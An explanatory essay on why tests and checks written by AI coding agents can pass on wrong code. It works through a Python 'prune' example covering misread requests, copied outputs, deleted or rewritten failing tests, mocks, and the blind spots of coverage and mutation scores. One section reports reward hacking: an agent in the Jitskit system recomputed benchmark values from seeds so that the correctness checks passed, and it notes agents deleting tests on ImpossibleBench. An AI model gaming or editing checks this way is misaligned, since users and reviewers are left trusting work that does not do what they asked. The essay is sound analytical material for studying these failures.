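# Tests that pass on wrong code: how generated tests and formal proofs can certify the wrong program

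## Tests, specifications and intent

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the output is acceptable. Programmers have long relied on it for much of their evidence that code works. Coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for editing files and running commands, now do a growing share of the work. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes agents that plan a change, write the code, run tests and revise, often on their own, and users who accept the result with little or no review. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a passing run shows that the two agree, but both can be wrong if the agent misunderstood the request before writing either.

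A small example makes this concrete. A user asks an agent to "remove log entries older than the cutoff", and the agent has to write a function `prune(entries, cutoff)`. Here are two versions it might produce:

```python
# correct
def prune(entries, cutoff):
    return [e for e in entries if e.day >= cutoff]

# backwards
def prune(entries, cutoff):
    return [e for e in entries if e.day < cutoff]
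```

Suppose the log holds one entry for each of days 1 to 10, and the cutoff is 8. The correct version returns days 8, 9 and 10, keeping day 8 because it is not older than the cutoff. The other version, which differs only in one comparison sign, returns days 1 to 7 and throws away the three newest entries. This is a *backwards change*, one that makes the program do the opposite of what the user asked.

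### What a test compares

People talking about testing often mix up several things that need separate names. The *program* is the code of `prune`, in either version. The *intent* is what the people responsible for the program want it to do. Much of the intent goes unwritten. The user presumably wants the log to stop growing while recent history stays available, and may also want to keep entries with a damaged date, though nobody mentioned those. A *specification* is any explicit statement of required behaviour. The user's sentence is one, and so is the more exact statement that the result must contain every entry whose day is at least the cutoff, and no other entry.

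A *test* consists of an input and a *test oracle*, which decides whether the observed output is right. The oracle is usually an expected value. For `prune`, the input might be the ten entries with cutoff 8, and the expected value days 8, 9 and 10. A *test suite* is a collection of tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, also separates the part of a test that sets up and calls the code from the part that encodes the expected behaviour.

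A specification can look clear and still fail to capture the intent. In Lahiri's example, two programmers both follow a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers but get different results. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one keeps a single copy of the repeated number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while the other drops it altogether and returns 1, 3, 4. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, wrote that requirements suffer less often from omissions and errors than from ambiguities that look definitive, and that people discover the conflicting readings only much later. He recommended checking whether each requirement is testable. For instance, he wanted to replace "real-time response" to status queries with limits of 2 seconds, 10 seconds and 2 minutes for three types of query.

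That is good advice, but it doesn't protect `prune`. The user's sentence is already testable and has one natural reading. An agent can still get it backwards, and will then write unambiguous tests for the wrong behaviour.

When the test runs, it compares the program's output only with its oracle, not with the sentence or the intent. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, built this into a formal model of testing that treats programs *P*, tests *T*, oracles *O* and specifications *S* as separate sets. (By "specification" they mean the true requirements, whatever any document contains, so their *S* corresponds to intent as defined above.) Correctness on a test is a three-way relation, corr<sub>t</sub>(*t*, *p*, *s*), which holds when program *p* does what *s* requires on test *t*. An oracle relates only tests and programs, *o* ⊆ *T* × *P*, so its verdict is only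 as good as its writer's attempt to approximate the true requirements.

The effect is easy to see with the input fixed at ten entries and cutoff 8, while only the oracle changes:

| What the oracle accepts | Correct version | Backwards version | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly days 8, 9 and 10 | pass | fail | fault-revealing |
| exactly days 1 to 7 | fail | pass | fault-enforcing |
| any list shorter than the input | pass | pass | weak |

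One version keeps exactly the entries the other discards, so their outputs differ on every log with at least one entry. Any such log will reveal the error to a tester who knows the correct output, but a tester who mistakenly expects the backwards version's output will see it pass every test, however many logs they try.

### The test oracle problem

A test's reliability therefore depends on where its expected value comes from. Researchers call the difficulty of telling desired from incorrect behaviour for a given input the *test oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. In a later survey, quoted in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, a hand-calculated value, a simulated result,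 or an informal description of the design or requirements. An expected value in a separate test file is external to the program, but if its author worked it out from the same idea as the code, it adds no outside information about what the program should do.

Barr and colleagues point out that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances determines what the output should be. They sorted 694 publications on oracles, from 1978 to 2012, into four groups. The largest, with 317, covers oracles that come from a formal specification. Such an oracle would catch the backwards `prune`, provided the specification had the comparison the right way round. Another 245 publications cover oracles that testers derive from some other artefact, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. If an older `prune` worked, comparing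 the two outputs would expose the inversion. But a new function has no older version, and when the user wants the behaviour to change, the older version's output is no longer the correct one.

Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, detect faults that would be obvious in almost any program, such as a crash. The backwards `prune` doesn't crash, so a crash check would miss it. The remaining 56 publications concern what to do without an automatic oracle, when a person has to check the output. Barr and colleagues thought this was normal in industry, where most testers had neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles.

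They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. `prune` is one of those cases, because the right output is just three dates, which the user would recognise at a glance. The practical problem with an unsupervised agent is that nobody shows the user the dates.

### Verification and validation

Two older software engineering terms, verification and validation, cover much of this. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Boehm, in 1984, with the question "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

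The slogans are more useful than the definitions behind them, which UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce from Boehm's 1984 article. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of the process for compliance with the software requirements. Read literally, this definition of validation doesn't include checking the requirements themselves, which may be wrong. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) makes a better distinction. Verification shows that the software corresponds to what somebody specified, and validation shows that the system meets its operational goals, which are much closer to intent. The same assessment remarks that practitioners had largely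 stopped trying to separate the two activities.

The backwards version of `prune` fails verification because it violates the user's sentence, and it fails validation because it deletes the entries the user wanted. Other changes fail only validation. Suppose the logging service already deletes old entries every night. A correct `prune` then does exactly what the sentence asks, but nobody needs it. This is a *pointless change*, and no test of `prune` will fail because of it, however good the test's oracle is.

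A test suite can at best verify code against the statement from which the test author took the expected values. A formal proof also compares a program with a written statement, though it covers far more inputs. If an agent takes the expected values from its own paraphrase, and that paraphrase reverses the meaning of the user's request, the suite verifies the code against the paraphrase, not the request.

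### The coding agent's loop

A coding agent usually reads the request and the files that seem relevant, edits the code, writes tests for the edit, and runs them. If anything fails, it reads the error output, revises something, and runs the tests again. When everything passes, it reports that the task is done.

In the bad case, the objects in that loop come from these places:

| Object | Who or what supplies it | For the backwards `prune` |
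|---|---|---|
| Intent | the user | a log that keeps its recent entries |
| Specification, as written | the user | "remove log entries older than the cutoff" |
| Specification, as understood | the agent | keep the entries older than the cutoff |
| Program | the agent | `e.day < cutoff` |
| Test input | the agent | ten entries, cutoff 8 |
| Test oracle | the agent | days 1 to 7 |
| Verdict | the test runner | pass |

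The user contributes one sentence, and everything below it in the table depends on how the agent interpreted that sentence. The test runner is independent of the agent only in that it executes the comparison faithfully, but the agent chose both sides of the comparison.

Chu and colleagues found that tools for generating tests commonly revise them using feedback from the compiler and from execution, and that this helps make the tests executable. Its contribution to oracle correctness varied from study to study, and they list it among the open challenges. A compiler error can show that a test calls a function that doesn't exist, but a failed assertion shows only that the code and the expected value disagree, not which of them to change.

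An agent that writes both code and tests stops revising when the two agree. If it misread the request the same way in both, they may agree on the first run, whereas an agent that understood the request but made a mistake in only one of them will see a test fail.

Lahiri counts even a single expected output as a small formal specification. On that view, an agent that writes tests is also writing specifications, and Lahiri's central worry that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct applies to them. In the loop above, the user is absent from when the agent starts work until it reports success.

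### Missing a fault and asserting it

A suite can pass on the backwards `prune` in two ways that call for different remedies. It may miss the fault. For example, its only input may be an empty log, for which both versions return an empty list, or its oracle may check only that the result is shorter than the input, which holds for both seven entries and three. Or it may encode the fault as correct behaviour by giving days 1 to 7 as the expected value.

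Staats and colleagues supply terms that make the difference exact. An oracle is *sound* for a test if a pass guarantees that the program is correct on that test:

*o*(*t*, *p*) ⇒ corr<sub>t</sub>(*t*, *p*, *s*)

It is *complete* if a program that is correct on the test always passes:

corr<sub>t</sub>(*t*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ *o*(*t*, *p*)

With ten entries and cutoff 8, the oracle that accepts any shorter list is unsound because it passes the backwards version, but complete because it never rejects a correct answer. The oracle that requires days 1 to 7 is neither sound nor complete, since it accepts the wrong output and rejects the right one. On an empty log, the backwards version gives the correct answer, so even a perfect oracle would not detect the fault.

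Staats and colleagues say that oracles in practice are rarely sound, for instance because they observe only some of a program's outputs. But engineers design most oracles to be complete, and researchers often assume completeness when they discuss how well a testing process works. The exceptions Staats and colleagues have in mind are mild, such as an oracle that rejects 1.3334 because the expected value is 1⅓. A fault-enforcing test, the chief concern here, departs from completeness much more seriously.

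The difference also matters when somebody fixes the fault. If no test checks the direction of the comparison, a colleague can reverse it and the suite still passes. If a test asserts the faulty behavior, the correction makes that test fail. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a "miss", where a tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, from a "false alarm", where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. A test that enforces the fault produces a miss when the agent reports success and a false alarm when the colleague repairs the code. If the colleague trusts the tests, or tells another agent to get the suite passing, the backwards comparison may well come back.

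Adding tests with new inputs or stricter oracles can expose a fault that the existing tests miss. But more tests don't help with a *shared misreading*, where the agent derived both the code and the tests from the same wrong interpretation of the request, if the new expected values also come from that interpretation. Twenty tests with inverted expectations look more thorough than one, but a colleague who corrects the code then has twenty failures to explain.

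## How code and tests come to share one mistake

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) classifies generated tests by running each one on both a faulty program and its corrected version. Besides fault-revealing, fault-enforcing and weak tests, it counts *invalid* tests, which fail on both versions. For a log with entries for days 7, 8 and 9 and a cutoff of 8, the correct `prune` returns days 8 and 9, and the backwards one returns day 7.

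| | Passes on the corrected code | Fails on the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the faulty code** | *fault-revealing*: expects days 8 and 9 | *invalid*: expects day 9 only |
| **Passes on the faulty code** | *weak*: uses an empty log, expects an empty list | *fault-enforcing*: expects day 7 |

Whoever wrote the invalid test got the direction of the comparison right but forgot that an entry on the cutoff day stays. A test's class depends on the fault being considered. The empty-log test is weak against a reversed comparison, but it would reveal a version of `prune` that crashes on an empty list.

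An agent has only one version of the code, so it can see whether a test passes on that version but not whether it would pass on a correct one. If the code is wrong, a failing test may be fault-revealing or invalid, and a passing test may be weak or fault-enforcing. There are at least five ways to end up with a suite in which every test passes on wrong code.

The example tests below share these definitions:

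```python
log = [Entry(day=d) for d in range(1, 11)]   # days 1 to 10

def days(entries):
    return [e.day for e in entries]
```

### Misreading the request

Suppose the agent takes "entries older than the cutoff" to describe what `prune` should return, when the user meant what it should throw away. It writes `e.day < cutoff`. Then it carefully works out the expected values from the same reading:

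```python
def test_keeps_entries_older_than_cutoff():
    assert days(prune(log, 8)) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]

def test_drops_entry_on_cutoff_day():
    assert days(prune([Entry(day=8)], 8)) == []

def test_drops_everything_if_all_recent():
    assert days(prune(log, 1)) == []
```

The tests cover a typical case, a boundary case and an extreme case, which is decent testing practice. All three pass on the backwards code and fail on the corrected code.

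Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give a notation for this. *S* is the written specification, and *Ŝ* is the builder's interpretation of it. From *Ŝ* the builder produces both the program *P* and its own test suite *T<sub>b</sub>*. There may also be a suite *T<sub>v</sub>* that the builder can see from the start. Writing acc<sub>*T*</sub>(*P*) for "*P* passes every test in *T*", the builder keeps revising until

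acc<sub>*T<sub>v</sub>* ∪ *T<sub>b</sub>*</sub>(*P*)

holds, and then reports success. What the builder ought to establish is *P* ⊨ *S*, that the program satisfies the specification. But *S* affects the stopping condition only through *T<sub>v</sub>*, if somebody took those tests from it, and through *Ŝ*. The user of `prune` supplied no tests, so *T<sub>v</sub>* is empty. If *Ŝ* ≠ *S*, then *P* and *T<sub>b</sub>* can agree with each other while both disagree with *S*.

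Let *s*(*x*) be the output that *S* requires on input *x*, and *ŝ*(*x*) the output that *Ŝ* requires. If the agent follows *Ŝ* without error, its program returns *ŝ*(*x*) and its tests check for *ŝ*(*x*). Every test then passes, so none can be fault-revealing, however many the agent writes. A test is weak where *ŝ*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) and fault-enforcing where they differ.

For the reversed `prune`, *ŝ* and *s* differ on every non-empty log, so nearly all the tests enforce the fault. A subtler misreading, that `prune` should also remove entries from the cutoff day, changes the result only when the log contains an entry from that day. Most tests would then be weak, and perhaps one boundary test would enforce the fault.

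If *T<sub>v</sub>* contained even one test from the user expecting days 8, 9 and 10, the backwards program would fail it, and the agent could not finish without changing either its code or the user's test. Having a second agent write the tests helps less reliably. Sion and April point out that this reduces the correlation only if the second agent doesn't inherit *Ŝ*, which it could do by reading the first agent's code or rationale.

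### Copying the output

Now suppose the agent understands the request perfectly well. It has the condition for removing an entry in mind, `e.day < cutoff`, and types it where Python expects the condition for keeping one. This is just a slip. The agent then needs an expected value for its test, so it runs `prune(log, 8)`, sees days 1 to 7, and pastes them in:

```python
def test_removes_old_entries():
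    assert days(prune(log, 8)) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]
```

The assertion is identical to one that came from the misreading, and only the test's name is different. The name describes removing old entries, but the assertion expects the code to return them. A careful reader might notice this contradiction, but a test runner doesn't check whether a test's name matches its assertion.

People do this too. The programmer Yossi Kreinin, in a comment Luu (2026) quotes in *agentic testing*, thinks fixed expected outputs encourage it in humans and machines alike, because it is easy to record what the code returned and convince yourself that it makes sense. If a test generates its inputs, the author has to write a check for whether any given output is right, which at least forces some thought about what "right" means.

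An agent can copy a mistake from code without running it. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, show tests that GitHub Copilot wrote for a function named `find_sum`, which returned `a + b + 1`. The tests expected 1 and 2 to give 4, 0 and 0 to give 1, and 100 and 200 to give 301. At the time, Copilot generated tests without executing them, so it must have got those numbers by reading the function. Mathews and Nagappan concede that, without a docstring, the extra 1 might have been deliberate, although the function's name makes that unlikely.

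Other papers report the same bias towards the implementation. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model became worse at recognising correct assertions when the accompanying code was buggy. Its justification for one rejection was that the method was "expected to return -2", a value taken from the implementation. In a Java case from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), buggy code used `String.equals` to compare a string with a `StringBuilder`, which also holds text but is a different type of object, so the comparison returns false even when the characters match. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test asserting it.

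Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, call this *error propagation*. They attribute it to the way a language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so that faulty code in the context shapes the tests that follow. In their experiments, tests written after faulty code found fewer faults than tests written independently of it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared buggy with fixed code in the prompt, and the buggy code led to more tests that validate the bug and fewer that expose it. These comparisons are good evidence that seeing the code affects the tests, but weaker evidence that the cause is how language models generate text, since a human tester who reads the code first might be swayed too.

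Copying outputs is sometimes right. A regression test records what a program does now so that somebody notices if a later change alters it. Charoosaei and colleagues mention EvoSuite and Randoop, test generators that predate language models and assert current behaviour by design. That makes sense for a `prune` that has worked for years, but if the agent wrote it a minute ago, the tests record behaviour that nobody has checked.

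### Repairing or discarding failing tests

Suppose the agent makes the same slip in the code, but this time takes its expected values from the request:

```python
def test_keeps_recent_entries():
    assert days(prune(log, 8)) == [8, 9, 10]     # fails

def test_empty_log():
    assert days(prune([], 8)) == []              # passes

def test_result_is_shorter():
    assert len(prune(log, 8)) < len(log)         # passes
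```

The user needs the failing test because it reveals the fault. If the agent concludes that the test must be wrong, it can easily get a clean run by deleting the test or changing its expected value to days 1 to 7. Deleting it leaves two weak tests. Changing the expected value makes the test enforce the fault instead of revealing it.

Some test generators have made this choice a fixed rule. Mathews and Nagappan describe how Codium's CoverAgent works:

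1. It measures coverage, the share of the code that the existing tests execute.
2. It has a model generate several tests.
3. It throws out those that don't compile or run.
4. It throws out those that fail on the current code.
5. Of the rest, it keeps only those that increase coverage.
6. It repeats the process, with instructions to avoid tests like the ones that failed.

The last step makes the problem worse because it steers the model away from the region where the bug is. Another tool, CoverUp, sends the details of a failure back to the model and asks for a test that works. Mathews and Nagappan thought this design might be even more likely to build bugs into tests.

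They also tried both tools on a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its Morse code table lacked the leading dot in the code for the digit 1, and the error remained from January 2016 to May 2019. Both tools discarded the tests that involved encoding a 1, so the finished suites contained no sign of the error.

The filter is useful because generated tests are often invalid. Most of the failing tests that CoverAgent rejected in Mathews and Nagappan's main experiment also failed on the reference solution. But a rule that accepts only tests that pass on the current code can't separate invalid tests from fault-revealing ones, because both fail. Charoosaei and colleagues conclude that if the code is faulty, every accepted test must be either weak or fault-enforcing. This follows from the rule alone, so using a more capable model doesn't change it. The solution is to investigate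 whether the fault lies in the code or the test, as they say developers do when a new test fails.

### Choosing inputs on which both versions agree

A suite can also miss the fault although every expected value in it is correct. If a test of `prune` checks the exact output, only an empty log will hide a reversed comparison. But many tests check less than the whole output, and then the choice of input matters a lot:

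```python
def test_keeps_half_the_log():
    assert len(prune(log, 6)) == 5
```

With a cutoff of 6, the correct version keeps days 6 to 10 and the backwards version keeps days 1 to 5, so both return five entries. With a cutoff of 8, the test would expect three entries, and the backwards version would fail by returning seven. Only a cutoff of 6 prevents a count of entries from detecting the reversal, and an agent might pick it because it is near the middle. Luu saw something similar when agents implemented the Zstd compression format and tested the order of a bitstream on palindromic input, which is the same in both directions.

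Tests miss smaller faults more easily. If the agent writes `>` instead of `>=`, the program goes wrong only for entries dated exactly on the cutoff. A test with entries on days 1, 2, 9 and 10 and a cutoff of 8 correctly expects days 9 and 10. Both versions pass, even though the test checks the full output, because no entry falls on day 8.

Mathews and Nagappan give a real example from Django, a web framework whose `timesince()` function crashed on dates with a time zone. Generated test suites ran most of the function's code but never tried it across different time zones. A reviewer would find nothing to correct in such a suite and would have to notice that an input was missing.

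### Replacing the part that matters with a mock

Programs often depend on things that are awkward to use in a test, such as a database or a web service. A *mock* is a stand-in that imitates one of them. (Purists reserve the word for one kind of stand-in, but most programmers use it for all of them.) Suppose `prune` is part of a nightly job, and the agent writes this test:

```python
def nightly_cleanup(store, cutoff):
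    store.save(prune(store.load(), cutoff))

def test_nightly_cleanup():
    recent = [Entry(day=d) for d in (8, 9, 10)]
    store = Mock()
    with patch("cleanup.prune", return_value=recent):
        nightly_cleanup(store, cutoff=8)
    store.save.assert_called_once_with(recent)
```

The test expects the job to save days 8, 9 and 10, which is what the user wants. But the `patch` line replaces `prune` with a stand-in that always returns those three entries, so the real function never runs, and the test passes even if the comparison in `prune` is backwards. The test does usefully check that the job saves whatever `prune` returns, but if no other test runs the real `prune`, a backwards comparison will go undetected.

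A mock can also reproduce an agent's mistake about the thing it replaces. Suppose a database's `since(date)` method returns the entries from that date onwards, but the agent thinks it returns the earlier ones. To remove old entries, the agent writes code that deletes everything `since(8)` returns, then tests it on a fake database where `since` does return the earlier entries. The test passes because days 8 to 10 survive, but in production the same code deletes them and keeps the older entries. This happens even though the agent understood the user's request and wrote the right expected value.

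Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that tests with mocks guarantee success only if the mocks match the real implementations. They examined commits (recorded sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They identified mocks by the names in the code and didn't check whether any hid a fault, so the study shows only that agents add mocks more often.

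Mocks can also hide that a change is pointless. If a logging service already deletes old entries, running a cleanup job against the real service would show that there is nothing left to remove. A test that runs the job against a fake store full of old entries makes the job look useful.

### Which mechanisms need a misreading

Only the first mechanism requires *Ŝ* ≠ *S*. Copying outputs and repairing tests can make tests accept a fault from any source, even a typo by an agent that interpreted the request correctly. They require only that the agent takes an expected value from the code rather than the request.

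Tests can have poor inputs or mocks even while the code is still correct. Sion and April describe a builder that implements *S* correctly but tests only the behaviours it considered. They call this *incomplete self-evidence*, and it was the only kind of failure they observed in their study. For example, a correct version of `prune` might come with tests that never include an entry on the cutoff day. If somebody later changes `>=` to `>`, the suite will still pass.

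A user can expose a misreading by asking the agent to restate the request. But an agent that made a slip in the code and copied the code's output into the test would restate the request correctly, and so would one that trusted a mock too much.

The mechanisms also combine. An agent that misread the request may still write one correct test by accident, perhaps by adapting an example from the documentation. That test fails on the wrong code, and the agent changes it to match the rest.

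### Good-faith mistakes and gaming the tests

Wrong code also passes its tests when an agent games them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, report a case from their own system, Jitskit. It uses language-model agents to write a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves each value under a key and looks it up by that key, and then to make the store faster over many rounds. The basic correctness check is that reading a key must return the last value written to it. The researchers chose key-value stores partly because they thought this check was too simple for an agent to get around.

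After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a roughly sixfold jump in throughput. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, inspected the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The agent had noticed that the benchmark computed each value from the key and a small seed, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The returned bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed. The entire workload fitted in memory because the store no longer kept the values. The store would have been useless for real data, such as customer addresses, which can't be recomputed from a seed.

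Sion and April's notation also covers this case. If the task ends when a program passes *T<sub>v</sub>*, any passing program is enough, and far more programs pass than satisfy *S*. An agent under pressure to increase speed will tend to find passing programs that are fast because they skip some of the work.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from hallucination. Reward hacking exploits an existing gap in the written requirements or in the conditions assumed for testing, and it needs neither deception nor intent. In hallucination, the agent works from a requirement or an assumption that it has made up. Nothing rewards the invention, and the evaluator accepts the result only if it relies on the same invention or lacks a check that would catch it. The misread `prune` fits the paper's description of hallucination. The user never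 asked to keep the old entries and discard the new ones, but the agent acted as if they had, and its own tests checked for the same invented requirement.

In both cases, an observer sees new code, a passing suite and a report that the task is done. Guessing at the agent's motives doesn't help much, because reward hacking doesn't require any. Reading the code may not distinguish the cases either. In another Jitskit run, the agent dropped the usual hash function, which spreads keys across storage slots, because the keys in the test data were closely packed integers that could serve directly as slot numbers. Liu and colleagues counted this as a hack because most real workloads have other kinds of keys. But they add that if the users' keys will also be closely packed integers, the right response is to write that into the specification, which makes the same code a legitimate optimisation.

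It is more useful to ask who supplied the tests. People supplied the benchmark and the initial checks for the key-value store, and the agent fitted a program to them, whereas the agent supplied its own tests for `prune`.

The remedies therefore differ. Liu and colleagues recommend benchmark values containing hidden randomness that the program can't reconstruct, plus checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data is still there. Hidden randomness wouldn't expose the misread `prune`, because the agent would still compute each expected result from the reversed reading. Showing the user a three-entry log and the entries that `prune` keeps would help. A similar demonstration would do little for the key-value store, because the agent could show a write followed by a correct read and the user would see nothing wrong.

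Some behaviour is hard to classify as gaming or sincere correction, especially editing a failing test. Sion and April cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests deliberately contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted the tests. Rewriting a test that the user supplied is a strong sign of gaming, but an agent that rewrites its own test may sincerely think the draft was wrong, and it may be right. The edit can look identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know who wrote the original test and where its expected value came from.

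## Why coverage and similar measures miss backwards and pointless changes

Few reviewers have time to trace where every expected value came from. They usually rely on quicker signs of a good suite: how many tests it has, how much of the code they run, whether they notice small deliberate errors, and whether they failed before the change. A suite for the backwards `prune` can do perfectly on all of these. Take the version that keeps entries with `e.day < cutoff`, and the three fault-enforcing tests that the agent wrote from its misreading:

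| Test | Days in the log | Cutoff | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 8 | days 1 to 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | nothing |
| C | 1 to 10 | 1 | nothing |

### Number of tests and coverage

The number of tests is the easiest measure to improve. The agent could add a test for each of the other eight cutoffs between 1 and 10, bringing the total to eleven tests that all enforce the fault.

The number of tests is an unreliable measure of a suite's quality, even when every expected value is correct. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a company's evaluation of AI-written tests on its own product, restored old bugs and ran the same suites with and without them. For one requirement, a suite of twenty scripts and a suite of five both looked professional and passed on the released product, but only one detected the restored bug. The main comparison covered only two requirements, so it doesn't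 show how often this happens.

*Line coverage* is the share of the program's lines that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of its possible decision outcomes that they trigger. The body of `prune` is a single line, so any call gives 100% line coverage. Test A makes the filter keep one entry and drop another, so branch coverage is also 100%. Deleting every assertion would leave coverage at 100%, because it depends only on which code runs. Chu and colleagues note the same limit in older test generators that search for inputs with high coverage, because coverage doesn't directly encode what the program is for.

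### Mutation score

Mutation testing is more demanding because it does depend on the assertions. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small edit, such as a different comparison sign. These copies are called *mutants*. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite *kills* it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills. (Testers leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no test could kill them.)

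For the filter in the backwards `prune`, a tool might try the five other comparison signs, plus a condition that is always true and one that is always false:

| Condition in the mutant | Result on test A's input | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| `e.day <= cutoff` | days 1 to 8 | A, B, C |
| `e.day > cutoff` | days 9 and 10 | A, C |
| `e.day >= cutoff` | days 8 to 10 | A, B, C |
| `e.day == cutoff` | day 8 | A, B, C |
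| `e.day != cutoff` | every day except 8 | A, C |
| `True` | days 1 to 10 | A, B, C |
| `False` | nothing | A |

The suite kills all seven mutants, so its mutation score is 100%. But the mutant with `e.day >= cutoff` is the correct program, which the tool produced by accident. All three tests fail on it, so the tool counts it as a fault that the suite detected.

A test kills a mutant if it passes on the submitted code and fails on the mutant. If the submitted code is faulty and the mutant is the corrected version, a test that kills it is fault-enforcing by definition. So whenever the correction is among the mutants, a suite can reach a 100% mutation score only if it contains a fault-enforcing test.

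Trying to raise the score can therefore make a suite worse. For example, a suite might have two weak tests. One checks that an empty log gives an empty list, and the other checks that pruning the ten-day log with cutoff 8 makes it shorter. They kill only the `True` mutant, so the suite scores one in seven. Adding test A raises the score to seven in seven, but the new suite rejects the correct comparison, `e.day >= cutoff`, which the old one accepted. An agent told to improve the score might even find that comparison in the list of surviving mutants and write a test specifically to reject it.

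When the submitted code is wrong, a test that expects the right answer can't improve the mutation score, because the test fails on that code and mutation testing starts from a suite that passes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, declined to compute mutation scores on buggy code because they would have had to exclude the tests that expose the bug.

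### Failing before and passing after

Another common rule is that a new test must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. This excludes tests that could never fail. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* recommends the rule as a condition for merging a bug fix, and adds that the test should fail for the expected reason, since a timeout or a missing dependency also makes a test fail.

If `prune` is a new function, any test of it fails before the function is written because there is nothing to call. Suppose instead that `prune` already existed as a placeholder that returned every entry. Tests A, B and C all fail at their assertions on the placeholder and pass on the backwards version. Correct tests with the same inputs would do worse, because only the correct version of A would fail on the placeholder. The correct result is to keep day 8 for B and all ten days for C, and the placeholder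 already does both.

A change that breaks working code can also satisfy the rule. Suppose `prune` is correct, a user reports that entries are missing from the log, and the agent wrongly concludes that the comparison is backwards. It writes test A, sees it fail, changes `>=` to `<`, and sees it pass. The change introduces the bug, even though the agent followed the same steps it would use for a correct fix.

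"Before" and "after" only put the two versions in order of time. A test that fails before and passes after is fault-revealing if the change repaired the code, and fault-enforcing if the change damaged it. To tell which, somebody has to know which version is right, and that is what the test was supposed to help establish. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* had this knowledge because the company had already diagnosed and fixed the bugs, and people verified by hand that each restored bug changed the product's behaviour. (About half the candidates didn't, so the evaluation dropped them.)

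In practice, agents often don't follow the rule. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. Among 5,439 patches that edited tests, only 8.7% came from runs in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. The figure was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. In about half of the patches, the agent wrote all its surviving tests after it had finished the necessary code. Skipping the rule didn't make these patches wrong, but it left less evidence that their tests could detect errors.

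### Properties that hold in both directions

Instead of fixed expected values, an agent can test general properties on thousands of random logs. It might choose these for `prune`:

- Pruning twice with the same cutoff gives the same result as pruning once.
- Every entry in the result was in the input.
- The remaining entries stay in their original order.
- Pruning two logs and joining the results is the same as joining the logs and then pruning.

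All four hold for the correct version and for the backwards one, on every possible log. In fact they hold for any function that goes through a list and keeps the entries meeting a fixed condition. Write *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for the entries of *x* that meet condition *c*. Every entry in *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) meets *c*, so filtering again removes nothing:

*F<sub>c</sub>*(*F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*)) = *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*)

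This argument holds for any *c*. The properties would catch a `prune` that duplicated or reordered entries, but they can't show which entries it should keep.

Some properties do have a direction, such as the rule that raising the cutoff should never add entries to the result. The correct version satisfies this rule, keeping three entries from the ten-day log with cutoff 8 and two with cutoff 9. The backwards version fails because it keeps seven and then eight. But whoever writes the property has to know the right direction, and an agent that has it backwards would assert that raising the cutoff never *removes* entries.

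### Changes nobody needed

A pointless change can score just as well without any mistake in its tests. Suppose `prune` is correct and an agent adds a guard:

```python
def prune(entries, cutoff):
    if entries is None:
        return []
    return [e for e in entries if e.day >= cutoff]

def test_none_gives_empty_list():
    assert prune(None, 8) == []
```

The only caller is the nightly cleanup job, which always passes a list. With the existing tests, the new test covers both outcomes of the guard. It kills the mutant that crashes because the guard is missing and the mutant that returns `None` instead of an empty list. It also failed before the change and passes now.

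The expected value isn't wrong either, since nobody specified what `prune(None, 8)` should do. The test shows how the guard behaves but can't show that anyone needed it, because the test itself supplies the `None`. To find out whether the guard was needed, somebody would have to look at the callers or ask the people responsible for the program.

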